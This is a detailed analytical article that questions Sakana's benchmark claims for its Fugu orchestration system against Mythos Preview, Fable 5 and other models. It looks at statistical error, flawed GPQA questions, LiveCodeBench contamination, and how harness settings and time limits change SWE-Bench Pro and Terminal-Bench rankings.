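Fugu missed nine questions, and Mythos Preview missed about eleven in a typical run. If they never missed the same question, b is 11 and c is 9, and the standard error is 2.3 points, no smaller than before. If Mythos Preview also missed all nine questions that Fugu missed, b is 2 and c is 0, and the standard error falls to 0.7 points. Strong models tend to miss the same hard questions, so the true standard error is probably between these two values.

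Nobody outside the two companies can work it out, because Sakana published only a total score for GPQA Diamond, without error bars, and Anthropic published only the average of its five runs.

Even if the systems disagreed on just two questions and Fugu won both, that wouldn't be enough to show that Fugu is better. One of two equally good systems would win both questions half the time, just as two coin tosses land the same way half the time. Repeated runs on the disputed questions could show whether Fugu wins them reliably, but two questions would still be very little evidence about science in general.

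### What other testers measured

In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own GPQA Diamond scores in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. Vals AI had also tested most of the models involved. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Model | Sakana's report | CAISI | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu and Fugu-Ultra | 95.5 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 94.6 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | – |
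| Fable 5 | – | – | 93.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | – | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 93.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 92.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 85.6 |

Two of Fugu's worker models matched its score without an orchestrator, GPT-5.5 in CAISI's test and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Vals AI's. Sakana's table lists both below Fugu because it uses the scores that OpenAI and Google reported.

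In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 alone beat Mythos Preview by five questions, compared with the two behind Sakana's claim. By Sakana's reasoning, this would show that GPT-5.5 surpasses Mythos Preview, but that conclusion would also be weak because the standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points. GLM-5.2 finished three questions behind Mythos Preview and one ahead of Opus 4.8, and these gaps are also too small to rank the three models.

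Mythos Preview got about three fewer questions right in CAISI's test than in Anthropic's, a difference larger than Fugu's lead. CAISI had access to a version without the outer layer of safeguards, so blocked questions are probably not the cause. Ordinary variation between runs or different settings could explain the difference.

Settings can matter far more than this. GLM-5.2 scored almost six points lower with Vals AI than with CAISI on the same 198 questions. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced its published score, so something in Vals AI's setup probably lowered the score. In a more extreme case, *The Metanym Game* (2026) reports a first run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 82 questions right. A limit on answer length had cut off many replies, and 103 contained no readable answer. The researchers raised the limit and reran only those 103 questions, which brought the total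 to 160.

The amount of reasoning also affects scores. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, which relays Epoch AI's test results, lists the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 84.9 with low effort and 93.1 with maximum effort. The same site lists a score of 93.6 from an Anthropic launch on May 28, the date of the Opus 4.8 system card. That score probably belongs to Opus 4.8, and if so, the 92.0 in Sakana's table is too low.

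None of this implies that companies inflate their scores. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models released up to 2025 with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. Seven of the published scores came from the models' developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. That gap is slightly larger than the lead in dispute, but it could be chance, and any tendency for developers to report higher scores would partly cancel out here because Sakana and Anthropic both reported their own results.

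### Flawed questions and the highest possible score

Some of the 198 questions may have no correct option, or more than one. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) divides invalid benchmark questions into those with ambiguous wording, those with a wrong answer key and those with faulty grading. For example, a grader might reject "4.00" when the answer key has "4". On a multiple-choice test like GPQA, faulty grading usually means the software failed to find the chosen letter in a long reply.

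*FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked seven Diamond questions as unreliable because its expert reviewers disagreed with the question writers about them. For several of the seven, one of the original experts had already expressed doubt. If the answer key is wrong on all seven, a model with perfect knowledge of science would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%.

LabIndex cites a higher estimate from Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. That would be about 16 questions and would lower the maximum valid score to about 92%. Many models have scored above 92%, so either the estimate is too high or models often choose the expected answer to a bad question. The second explanation is plausible because a misprint in a formula can leave the intended answer obvious, and a model may have learned the same misconception that the question's writer had. Models may also have seen the answers in training,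 because the test has been public since 2023.

Bad questions are hard to identify from models' answers alone. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together, and flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. On questions like these, weaker models guessed almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. An error in the key would produce that pattern, but so would a very tempting wrong option, and GPQA's writers included tempting options on purpose.

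A few bad questions matter a lot when scores are as high as Fugu's. If both systems missed all seven unreliable questions, only two of Fugu's nine misses and four of Mythos Preview's eleven would be real mistakes. A system also loses a point for getting the science right when the answer key is wrong.

By late 2026 the best scores were only slightly higher than Fugu's. In Epoch AI's runs, as relayed by LLM Reference, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 96.4 in October and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 95.8. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3, but at 96.1 with a higher effort setting, which one would expect to improve the score. A score of 96.4 means about 191 correct answers. The *FindTheFlaws* reviewers also considered 191 questions reliable, although nobody has shown that they are the same questions.

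Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the test is saturated. When the firm archived its leaderboard in September, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then seven months old, was still first, two points ahead of the much newer Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, a month before Sakana used it to rank Fugu above Mythos. Epoch AI recommends that new reasoning tests give up at least one familiar convenience, for example by including images or setting problems that no human expert can yet solve.

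### Did Fugu surpass a whole model class?

Sakana attributed the result "purely" to orchestration. That is doubtful, because in Sakana's own scores Fugu-Ultra's teams of workers did no better than plain Fugu's single worker. Any benefit must have come from choosing the right worker, which was mostly Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 for questions that needed heavy mathematics. Choosing may have helped a little, since Fugu beat Google's published score for Gemini by just over two questions, but it only equaled the score that Vals AI measured for Gemini alone.

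The claim also covers Fable 5, which Vals AI measured at 93.2. Because Opus 4.8 supplied some of those answers, a lead over that score would partly reflect Anthropic's safeguards rather than Fable 5's knowledge of science.

Other tests that include science don't support a general lead either. Fugu-Ultra trailed Mythos Preview by 6.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which has far more questions and on which scores are much further from the maximum. CAISI also ran FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems that aren't multiple choice. Mythos Preview scored 83.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0, the reverse of their order on GPQA Diamond. That gap is only about one standard error, so it doesn't prove that Mythos is better, but it is larger than the gap Sakana relied on.

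Sakana could fairly have claimed that Fugu answers difficult multiple-choice science questions about as well as Mythos Preview. In June that would have been useful to customers who couldn't get Mythos, although they could have done about as well on such questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 alone.

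## LiveCodeBench: old problems and scores from different testers

Fugu's largest known win over a Mythos-class model is on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Fugu-Ultra solved 93.2% of them and plain Fugu 92.9%, while Fable 5 solved 89.8%.

The losing model here is Fable 5, not Mythos. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* lists Mythos Preview among the models that Fugu beat on this test, but there is no Mythos score on record. Sakana took the 89.8 from Vals AI, whose *LiveCodeBench* (2026) has 143 results, none of them for Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 would probably have scored about the same as Fable 5, since contest problems rarely involve the subjects that trigger Fable 5's safeguards.

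### How the benchmark works

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han, Gu and colleagues, 2024) collects new problems over time from three contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, to reduce contamination. Each problem is dated, so a tester who knows when a model's training data ends can keep only the problems published later, which the model can't have memorized. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the collection grew from 612 problems in the third release to 1,055 in the sixth, known as v6.

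A test on one problem has three steps:

1. The model reads the problem and a few sample inputs with their correct outputs.
2. It writes a Python program.
3. The harness runs the program on hidden tests, which the model hasn't seen.

The program has to be fast as well as correct. Suppose a problem asks for the two closest numbers in a list of 200,000. Checking every pair takes about 20 billion comparisons, too many for a time limit of a few seconds. Sorting the list first and comparing only neighbors takes a fraction of a second.

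### Luck is an unlikely explanation

Fugu-Ultra solved 983 of the 1,055 problems, and Fable 5's score corresponds to about 947. Fugu-Ultra's lead is about 36 problems, compared with fewer than two questions on GPQA Diamond.

The standard errors are about 0.8 points for Fugu-Ultra and 0.9 for Fable 5. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.8² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 points

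The lead of 3.4 points is nearly three times the estimated standard error. Two equally good systems would differ by this much in only about one test in 200. Because both systems were tested on the same kind of problems, and probably the same ones, the true standard error is likely to be smaller than this estimate.

This calculation accounts for chance in the choice of problems, but not for chance in how a model answers them on a single run. The error bars that Vals AI publishes for single-run tests also leave out the second kind. But with over a thousand problems, lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, so something other than chance probably produced the gap, though not necessarily Fugu's skill.

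### Problems the models may have seen

Sakana used all 1,055 problems, which date from May 2023 to April 2025. The newest were 14 months old when Fugu launched. According to systems-analysis.ru, v6 was still the latest public release in July 2026, so Sakana had no newer LiveCodeBench problems to use. The models it tested had probably trained on data from after April 2025. If so, even using only the newest problems would not rule out contamination.

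Sakana's researchers were more selective when they tested Trinity, the forerunner of plain Fugu. They used 175 recent problems, the same number that v6 added to the previous release.

Contamination can greatly inflate scores on contest problems. *LiveBench*, a paper about another benchmark that adds new questions over time, cites two studies, one by Jain and colleagues, in which models' performance dropped sharply on Codeforces problems published after their training data ended.

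Some developers openly train on LiveCodeBench problems. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a programming model whose training set includes the problems from before August 2024. Nous Research tested the model fairly, using only the 454 later problems. But well over half of the problems in Sakana's test were already circulating in a training dataset for programming models, and a developer who used that dataset without checking the dates would have trained on those test problems.

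PaperNotes' *Multi-LCB*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, describes a version of LiveCodeBench that gives models the same problems in 12 programming languages. It reports that models were overfitted to Python, meaning that their skill carried over poorly to other languages, and that contamination varied by language. A high score on the Python-only original may therefore overstate a model's general programming ability.

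None of this explains why Fugu scored higher, because Fable 5 may have been trained on the same problems. Contamination would have to help Fugu more, which could happen if each worker had memorized different problems and Fugu had learned which worker to use for each one. Sakana says that its test benchmarks were not in Fugu's training data, but it trained Fugu-Ultra partly on public data, where old contest problems are common. There is no direct evidence that contamination helped Fugu more.

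### Two testers and two harnesses

Sakana ran Fugu itself, while Vals AI had tested all of the rival models.

Like Sakana, Vals AI used v6, asked for Python programs and ran them on hidden tests. It describes the set as over 1,000 problems from May 2023 to 2025, which fits Sakana's 1,055. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists maximum effort and a limit of 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, so Sakana did not compare Fugu with a weakened Fable 5.

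The known difference is in the harness. A Python program can read its input as text or as raw bytes through sys.stdin.buffer, which is often faster and which contest programmers often use. Sakana found that its harness, EvalScope, didn't support sys.stdin.buffer, so correct programs that used it crashed. Sakana fixed the input routine before testing Fugu.

The developer wasiahmad (2026), in *Prompting fix to improve LCB score for GPTOSS*, reported frequent crashes from the same fault when testing OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models in a different harness. To prevent them, he told the models to avoid the feature. He didn't publish scores from before the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

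Vals AI doesn't say whether its harness supports the feature. If the harness doesn't, Fable 5 and Fugu's workers lost points for correct programs, while Fugu did not.

Some of Vals AI's results suggest that its scores depend on more than programming skill. GPT-5.5 scored 85.3, below the older and much smaller GPT-5 Mini at 86.6. GLM-5.2 scored 69.5, almost 12 points below its predecessor, GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 wrote more per problem than any other model on the list, so some of its answers may have hit a length limit.

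Other published scores are generally higher. The Chinese company DeepSeek included LiveCodeBench in the technical report for its own model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026):

| Model | Vals AI | DeepSeek's report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 91.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.5 | 93.5 | 6.0 |

The average difference is 4.0 points, more than Fugu-Ultra's lead over Fable 5. If Fable 5 gained that much under another tester, it would score 93.8 and beat Fugu-Ultra. DeepSeek could also mix testers as Sakana did and claim that its single open-weight model beats Fugu-Ultra by 0.3 points.

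DeepSeek's column isn't a fully reliable standard either. Its Kimi score matches the one on Kimi's own model card, as reproduced by NVIDIA, so DeepSeek may have copied it. DeepSeek also doesn't give the date range of the problems it used, and a different selection could explain some of the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score also depended on the effort setting, at 89.8 on high and 93.5 on maximum.

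Fugu and Fable 5 both solve about nine problems in ten, but Sakana's and Vals AI's runs differ too much for a 3.4-point gap to show which model is better. Running Fable 5 in Sakana's repaired harness would have been a fair test, but the model had been withdrawn ten days before Fugu's launch.

### What a perfect chooser would score

Sakana credits orchestration for Fugu's results. On LiveCodeBench, almost all of the benefit would have to come from choosing the right worker. Plain Fugu calls one worker per problem, without retrying, and scored 92.9, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.5, Opus 4.8 at 87.8 and GPT-5.5 at 85.3. Fugu-Ultra can use several workers and have them check each other, but it solved only three more problems.

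To see how much choosing could add, imagine that every worker has already attempted every problem, and that a perfect chooser picks a correct program whenever there is one. Its score is the share of problems that at least one worker solves:

score = 1 − share of problems that every worker fails

Going by Vals AI's scores, the three workers fail on 11.5%, 12.2% and 14.7% of the problems. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the other two workers fail on every problem that Gemini fails on, and the perfect chooser scores 88.5%, the same as Gemini alone. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on only

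0.115 × 0.122 × 0.147 ≈ 0.002

of the problems, and the chooser scores 99.8%. Plain Fugu's 92.9% is within this range, so the explanation is possible.

Fugu would still have to choose workers very well. Gemini missed about 122 problems in Vals AI's test, and plain Fugu missed 75. Fugu would have needed to send at least 47 of the problems Gemini missed to a worker that could solve them, and more if it sent any problem that Gemini could solve to a worker that couldn't.

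Plain Fugu's task is also harder than the perfect chooser's, because it picks a worker before either worker has written a program. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of problem. One worker solves 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second, and another worker does the reverse. Each scores 75% alone. A router that always sends a problem to the stronger worker for that kind scores 90%. A perfect chooser that looks at both finished programs scores 96% if the workers' errors are independent, because it can also pick the weaker worker's program when only that one is correct.

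Luck of this kind is common on LiveCodeBench. wasiahmad had the larger GPT-OSS model attempt each of 315 problems ten times. It solved 87.0% of them on an average attempt and 93.0% at least once. A perfect chooser could therefore gain six points even if all the workers were equally skilled. Plain Fugu can't get this gain because it can't tell in advance which attempt will succeed.

Plain Fugu can use lasting differences between its workers. For example, the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* describes Gemini as good at implementing known algorithms and GPT models as better at combining several ideas on the hardest problems. But Sakana published no problem-by-problem results for LiveCodeBench, so it's unclear whether this difference is large enough to produce a 4.4-point gain over Gemini.

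### LiveCodeBench Pro

Sakana ran a cleaner comparison on a second benchmark. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) had olympiad medalists examine how models handle contest problems. The benchmark was very difficult at first. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, according to results copied in UK Government BEIS's *LiveCodeBench-Pro*.

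For this test, Sakana ran both Fugu and the workers on problems from the second quarter of 2025. It allowed the workers up to five retries when they ran out of time or space. The problems are still old enough that they could have been in the models' training data, but all of the scores came from Sakana's own tests.

| Model | LiveCodeBench (workers run by Vals AI) | LiveCodeBench Pro (all run by Sakana) |
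|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Plain Fugu | 92.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 82.9 |

Plain Fugu scored 4.4 points above Gemini, its best worker on LiveCodeBench, but 0.6 points below GPT-5.5, its best worker here. Sending every problem to GPT-5.5 would have worked at least as well as choosing a worker for each one.

GPT-5.5 also moves from last place to first among the workers, and it is the only system in the table that scores higher on Pro than on LiveCodeBench. The hardest problems may suit it, as Sakana's description of GPT models would predict. But this result and its odd position below GPT-5 Mini together suggest that Vals AI's test underrated GPT-5.5. If so, some of Fugu's apparent gain on LiveCodeBench came from the change of tester.

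Fugu-Ultra still leads GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points on Pro, so planning and checking may help on harder problems. Sakana didn't say how many problems the set contains. If it had 200 and the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about three points. The set would need about 1,300 problems for the lead to reach two standard errors, which is more than LiveCodeBench collected in two years.

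Sakana's results for Pro include no score for Fable 5 or Mythos. Fugu's win over Fable 5 in contest programming therefore comes only from the older benchmark, where different testers ran the two systems.

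## SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench: how the harness changes the order

On SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a model may run hundreds of commands before it finishes, whereas a LiveCodeBench problem takes one reply. The harness affects every one of those commands. Published Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for Claude Opus 4.8 range from 69.7 to 85.0. The lowest score puts it below both Fugu-Ultra and GLM-5.2, and the highest puts it above both.

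### What the tasks look like

Xiang Deng and colleagues introduced SWE-Bench Pro in 2025. Its 731 public tasks come from actively maintained software projects, and a typical fix changes several files. The model gets the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, then edits the code. To succeed, the edited code must pass the tests that the original code failed and keep passing the ones it already passed.

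One task is the one-time-password bug in Teleport, a program that controls access to servers. Fugu-Ultra solved it by having GPT-5.5 take a fresh look. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report*, the right fix makes the two interfering processes on the user's machine share one input reader. A patch to the server, where the error message appears, could look sensible and still score zero.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security. Each task runs in its own container, a sealed-off Linux system, and comes with a human-written solution. According to Snorkel AI, the tests check the container's final state, so any method that produces the right result counts.

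In an example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the model has to train fastText, a small text classifier, on a folder of Yelp reviews. The saved classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and label at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews correctly. These requirements conflict because fastText stores numbers for each word and phrase it learns, and storing more can improve accuracy but makes the file bigger. A model will often need several training runs to meet both requirements, and each run takes time. If the classifier is small enough but only 61% accurate, the model gets no credit for the task.

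Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench dates from May 2026. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported fixing 28 of the 89 tasks, including eight that had allowed too little time, memory or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In another task, the instructions specified a query in one database language, but the tests required a different one. Z.ai's corrected version of the benchmark contributed to 11 of the fixes.

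### Plain Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro

| System | SWE-Bench Pro | Who reported the score | Known harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 80.0 | Anthropic | – |
| Fugu-Ultra | 73.7 | Sakana | Mini-SWE-agent |
| Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | Anthropic | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.1 | Z.ai | OpenHands |
| Plain Fugu | 59.0 | Sakana | Mini-SWE-agent |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | OpenAI | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | Google | – |

With 731 tasks, the standard error of each score is between 1.5 and 1.9 points. Fable 5's lead over Fugu-Ultra is nearly three standard errors of the difference, and Fugu-Ultra's lead over Opus 4.8 is nearly two.

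Sakana likened Fugu-Ultra's gain over its best worker model to the gain from a new generation of models. The comparison is fair on SWE-Bench Pro, where Fugu-Ultra scored 4.5 points above Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9 points above Opus 4.7. On Terminal-Bench, Fugu-Ultra's gain over GPT-5.5 was 3.9 points by Sakana's figures, less than half the 8.5-point gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

Plain Fugu's score is harder to explain. It is 10.2 points below that of Opus 4.8, or about 75 tasks, although Fugu could have sent every turn to Opus. Picking one of the three named workers at random for each task would give an expected score of

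(69.2 + 58.6 + 54.2) / 3 ≈ 60.7

so by the published scores, plain Fugu did slightly worse than random choice.

The harness may be partly responsible. Sakana chose a minimal one, Mini-SWE-agent, while the makers of the other models could choose a harness and instructions that suited their models. Z.ai, for example, used OpenHands with custom instructions, according to Tabbit's *GLM-5.2 Official Release Notes and Complete Benchmark Table (Z.ai Blog)* (2026). Opus 4.8 might not reach 69.2 in Mini-SWE-agent. But a high score is possible in that harness, since Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7 with the same named workers. Sakana also repeated its test in another harness and reported consistent results.

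Bad routing could also explain it. Plain Fugu scored almost the same as GPT-5.5, as we would expect if it had sent most of its turns to that model. On Terminal-Bench, both versions of Fugu used GPT-5.5 more than any other worker, and it was the strongest of the three there, according to Sakana's figures. Favoring GPT-5.5 in the same way on SWE-Bench Pro would lower Fugu's scores.

Switching workers mid-task may also do some damage, because the new worker inherits the previous worker's edits, including any mistakes. Sakana isolates Fugu-Ultra's workers from one another but describes no similar protection for plain Fugu.

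Sakana could separate these explanations by running Opus 4.8 alone in Mini-SWE-agent. A score near 59 would suggest that the harness is responsible, and a score near 69 would suggest that the routing is. Sakana hasn't published such a run.

### Opus 4.8 at 74.6 and at 85.0

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sakana lists Opus 4.8 at 74.6, well below Fugu-Ultra's 82.1. Z.ai lists it at 85.0, above GLM-5.2's 81.0. If 74.6 is the right number for Opus, both newcomers beat it. If 85.0 is right, both lose. (Fugu-Ultra's lead over GLM-5.2 is 1.1 points, or one task, so the test can't rank those two.)

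Both companies name the same harness, Terminus 2, a basic one from Terminal-Bench's developers. It sends the model the contents of the terminal screen, and the model replies with commands in JSON, a structured text format. Terminus 2 enters the commands and sends back the new screen. If a reply isn't valid JSON, it prompts the model again with a warning.

The 74.6 matches the score on Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard, which gives a margin of ±2.4. A member of the Terminal-Bench team ran the test on May 29, the day after Anthropic released the model. The published benchmark command makes five attempts at each task and keeps the task's own time limit. *Claude Opus 4.8 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that Anthropic printed the same score in its system card.

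The origin of the 85.0 is less certain. Z.ai's notes, copied in AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2*, describe Terminus 2 runs with four hours per task, up to 500 rounds of commands, and replies of up to 48,000 tokens. Those settings may apply only to Z.ai's own models. The six models from other developers in that row all have whole-number scores, while GLM-5.1 has 63.5. Six scores would all end in .0 by chance about once in a million times, so Z.ai probably copied rounded numbers from somewhere else.

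One candidate is Artificial Analysis, which also tested models in Terminus 2. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a limit of two hours for each task, or the task's own limit if longer. The firm saw no consistent effect from its limits, which suggests that raising them from two hours to four would change little. Either way, Opus 4.8 probably had much more time when it scored 85.0 than when it scored 74.6.

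Time would matter most for slow models, and the scores mostly fit that. Vals AI also ran Terminus 2 with time limits modeled on the official ones, and it recorded how long each model took:

| Model | Average time per task (Vals AI) | Vals AI | Official leaderboard | Z.ai's table | Z.ai minus Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 min 50 s | 70.8 | 70.3 | 74 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 min 7 s | 76.4 | 78.2 | 84 | 7.6 |
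| GLM-5.2 | 13 min 41 s | 67.8 | – | 81.0 | 13.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 min 30 s | 71.9 | 74.6 | 85 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15 min 35 s | 61.1 | – | 75 | 14.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 15 min 41 s | 56.9 | – | 63.5 | 6.6 |

The two fast models score 3 to 8 points higher in Z.ai's table than with Vals AI, while all of the four slow ones except GLM-5.1 score 13 to 14 points higher. A strict time limit would produce this pattern, and it would hurt Opus 4.8 more than GPT-5.5. The pattern doesn't prove that a time limit is the cause, since the testers may have differed in other ways.

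The effort setting used for Opus 4.8 is unclear. The default is high, and Anthropic offers two higher levels, extra and max. Zeeb says most of Anthropic's reported scores are at default effort, while jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, says the system card's standard setting was max. Z.ai's notes don't list an effort level for Opus. Higher effort may not help on a timed test, because a model that thinks longer runs out of time more often.

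The 85.0 is the better number for comparing Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.2, because GLM-5.2's 81.0 also came from a run with a generous limit. When Vals AI tested both models under its own limits, Opus 4.8 was again about four points ahead.

Fugu-Ultra's score of 82.1 is harder to compare because Sakana hasn't said what time limit it used. If Sakana allowed several hours, the score is comparable with Z.ai's figures, and Fugu-Ultra trails two of its own workers, Opus 4.8 at 85 and GPT-5.5 at 84. If Sakana kept the official limits, Fugu-Ultra beat all three of its workers, even though using several models to plan and check work takes more time than using one. Sakana's claim that orchestration improved on the best worker therefore depends on the unpublished time limit.

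The order of Fugu-Ultra and Fable 5 also depends on the harness. Anthropic reported 84.3 for Fable 5, 2.2 points ahead of Fugu-Ultra. On the official leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 83.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, but 80.4 in Terminus 2, where Fugu-Ultra would lead by 1.7 points. Each of these gaps is two tasks or fewer.

### Other conflicts in Z.ai's numbers

Z.ai's table has a second Terminal-Bench row, labeled "Best Reported Harness", where GLM-5.2 beats Opus 4.8 by 82.7 to 78.9, with both run in Claude Code. The label can't be right for Opus, which scores 85 in the row above.

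The two Claude Code scores also come from different test conditions. Opus 4.8's score matches the official leaderboard. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai removed the time limit and raised the maximum reply length from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its 3.8-point lead may be due more to those changes than to the model.

GLM-5.1, the previous version, also has two scores. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, gives 62.0, while its benchmark table and The Decoder's report give 63.5. Both scores appear beside GLM-5.2's 81.0, so both presumably refer to Terminus 2. Z.ai gives no separate time limit or effort setting for the 62.0. The difference is little more than one task, which a second run or an outdated draft could easily explain. GLM-5.2 scored at least 17.5 points higher in either case.

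The discrepancy is bigger for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. Z.ai reports a score of 69, while the official leaderboard lists 58.7. This 10.3-point gap is almost the same size as the one between Opus 4.8's two scores, which also share a harness name, so readers can't tell from the name alone what resources a model had.

### Holding the model fixed

Several tests from 2026 ran one model in more than one harness. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores for seven models, each tested in its maker's harness and in Terminus 2:

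| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1 (Codex) | 36.9 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3 (Codex) | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1 (Codex) | 68.5 | 10.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5 (Claude Code) | 51.5 | 7.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 70.1 (Claude Code) | 63.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.9 (Gemini CLI) | 54.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1 (Gemini CLI) | 70.7 | −3.6 |

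The order of models changes with the harness. GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points when each uses its maker's harness, but trails it by 9.0 points when both use Terminus 2.

Repairs to Terminal-Bench can also change which harness scores higher. On version 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 in Claude Code and 62.9 in Terminus 2. The repairs in version 2.1 added 12.1 points to the Claude Code score and only 0.9 to the Terminus 2 score, which put Claude Code ahead.

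Time seems to explain much of the gap for OpenAI's models. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving an OpenAI model from Codex, the company's own harness, to Terminus 2 lowered its score on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task, so they concluded that the models were running out of time in Terminus 2 rather than being unable to do the tasks. This also makes a longer time limit a more plausible explanation for Opus 4.8's ten extra points.

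A maker's own harness doesn't always raise a model's score, however. Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 at 76.4 in Terminus 2 and 57.3 in Codex, whereas the official leaderboard lists 78.2 and 83.4. The two Codex scores differ by 26 points, even though the model and the named harness are the same.

One possible reason is that Codex ran GPT-5.5 at a lower reasoning effort. In Vals AI's test, GPT-5.5 spent less than half as long on each task in Codex as in Terminus 2. Epoch AI warns that some harnesses set or adjust a model's reasoning effort themselves, in ways that a tester can't correct or even see.

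Open-weight models can be even more sensitive to the harness. Wizwand's *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0* collects February 2026 results for models in four setups. Kimi K2.5 scored 49.4 in Terminus 2 and 9.0 in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M2.1 improved from 32.6 in Terminus 2 to 42.7 in Claude Code. Switching the command format in Terminus 2 from JSON to XML lowered Kimi K2.5's score by 10.6 points and raised the score of GLM-4.7, an older Z.ai model, by 7.8. Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by less than seven points across all four setups.

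### A common harness or the best one

Zeeb argues for comparing models in a common harness, because companies usually pick the harness that makes their own model look best. If two models have the same tools, instructions and time, a difference in their scores is easier to attribute to the models. Terminus 2 also doesn't belong to any of the companies being compared.

But an independent harness can still favor some models over others. One that requires JSON favors models that write JSON reliably, and one with a strict time limit favors fast models. Speed is useful to customers, but it depends partly on how busy the company's servers are, so a model could lose points because its maker was short of chips on the day of the test.

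The argument for testing each model in its maker's best harness is that customers use that harness. Somebody who pays for Opus 4.8 to write software will probably run it in Claude Code or a similar product, with tools for searching and editing files, rather than in Terminus 2. A score from a bare harness may underestimate how well the model works for that person. Companies also train their models for their own harnesses, so testing a model without its harness leaves out part of the product.

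Sakana describes Fugu as a model that builds its own harness for each request. Running Fugu-Ultra and GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 therefore gives them the same outer harness, but Fugu-Ultra adds a second one inside it. It would be at least as fair to compare Fugu-Ultra with GPT-5.5 in Codex, a combination customers already had. Its official score was 83.4, slightly above Fugu-Ultra's 82.1.

It would be best to publish both scores, with the time limit, effort setting and number of runs for each. Comparing models run under different settings is the worst practice, and Z.ai did this when it compared an untimed run of GLM-5.2 with a timed run of Opus 4.8.

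### Where the scores stood in late 2026

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is close to saturated, but its testers still disagree. GPT-6 Astra, run in Codex, leads the official leaderboard with 87.4, according to Snorkel AI's listing. Harbor (2026), which hosts the leaderboard, shows the same top score in a list last updated on September 3. Snorkel AI's list no longer includes Opus 4.8's old Terminus 2 result, and the 74.6 still listed there is Claude Sonnet 5's.

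Vals AI's final ranking, from October, has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.6, while Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* has Claude Fable 5.1 first with 91.4. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai reports 88.2 for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Vals AI measured GLM-5.3 at 71.5, almost 17 points lower.

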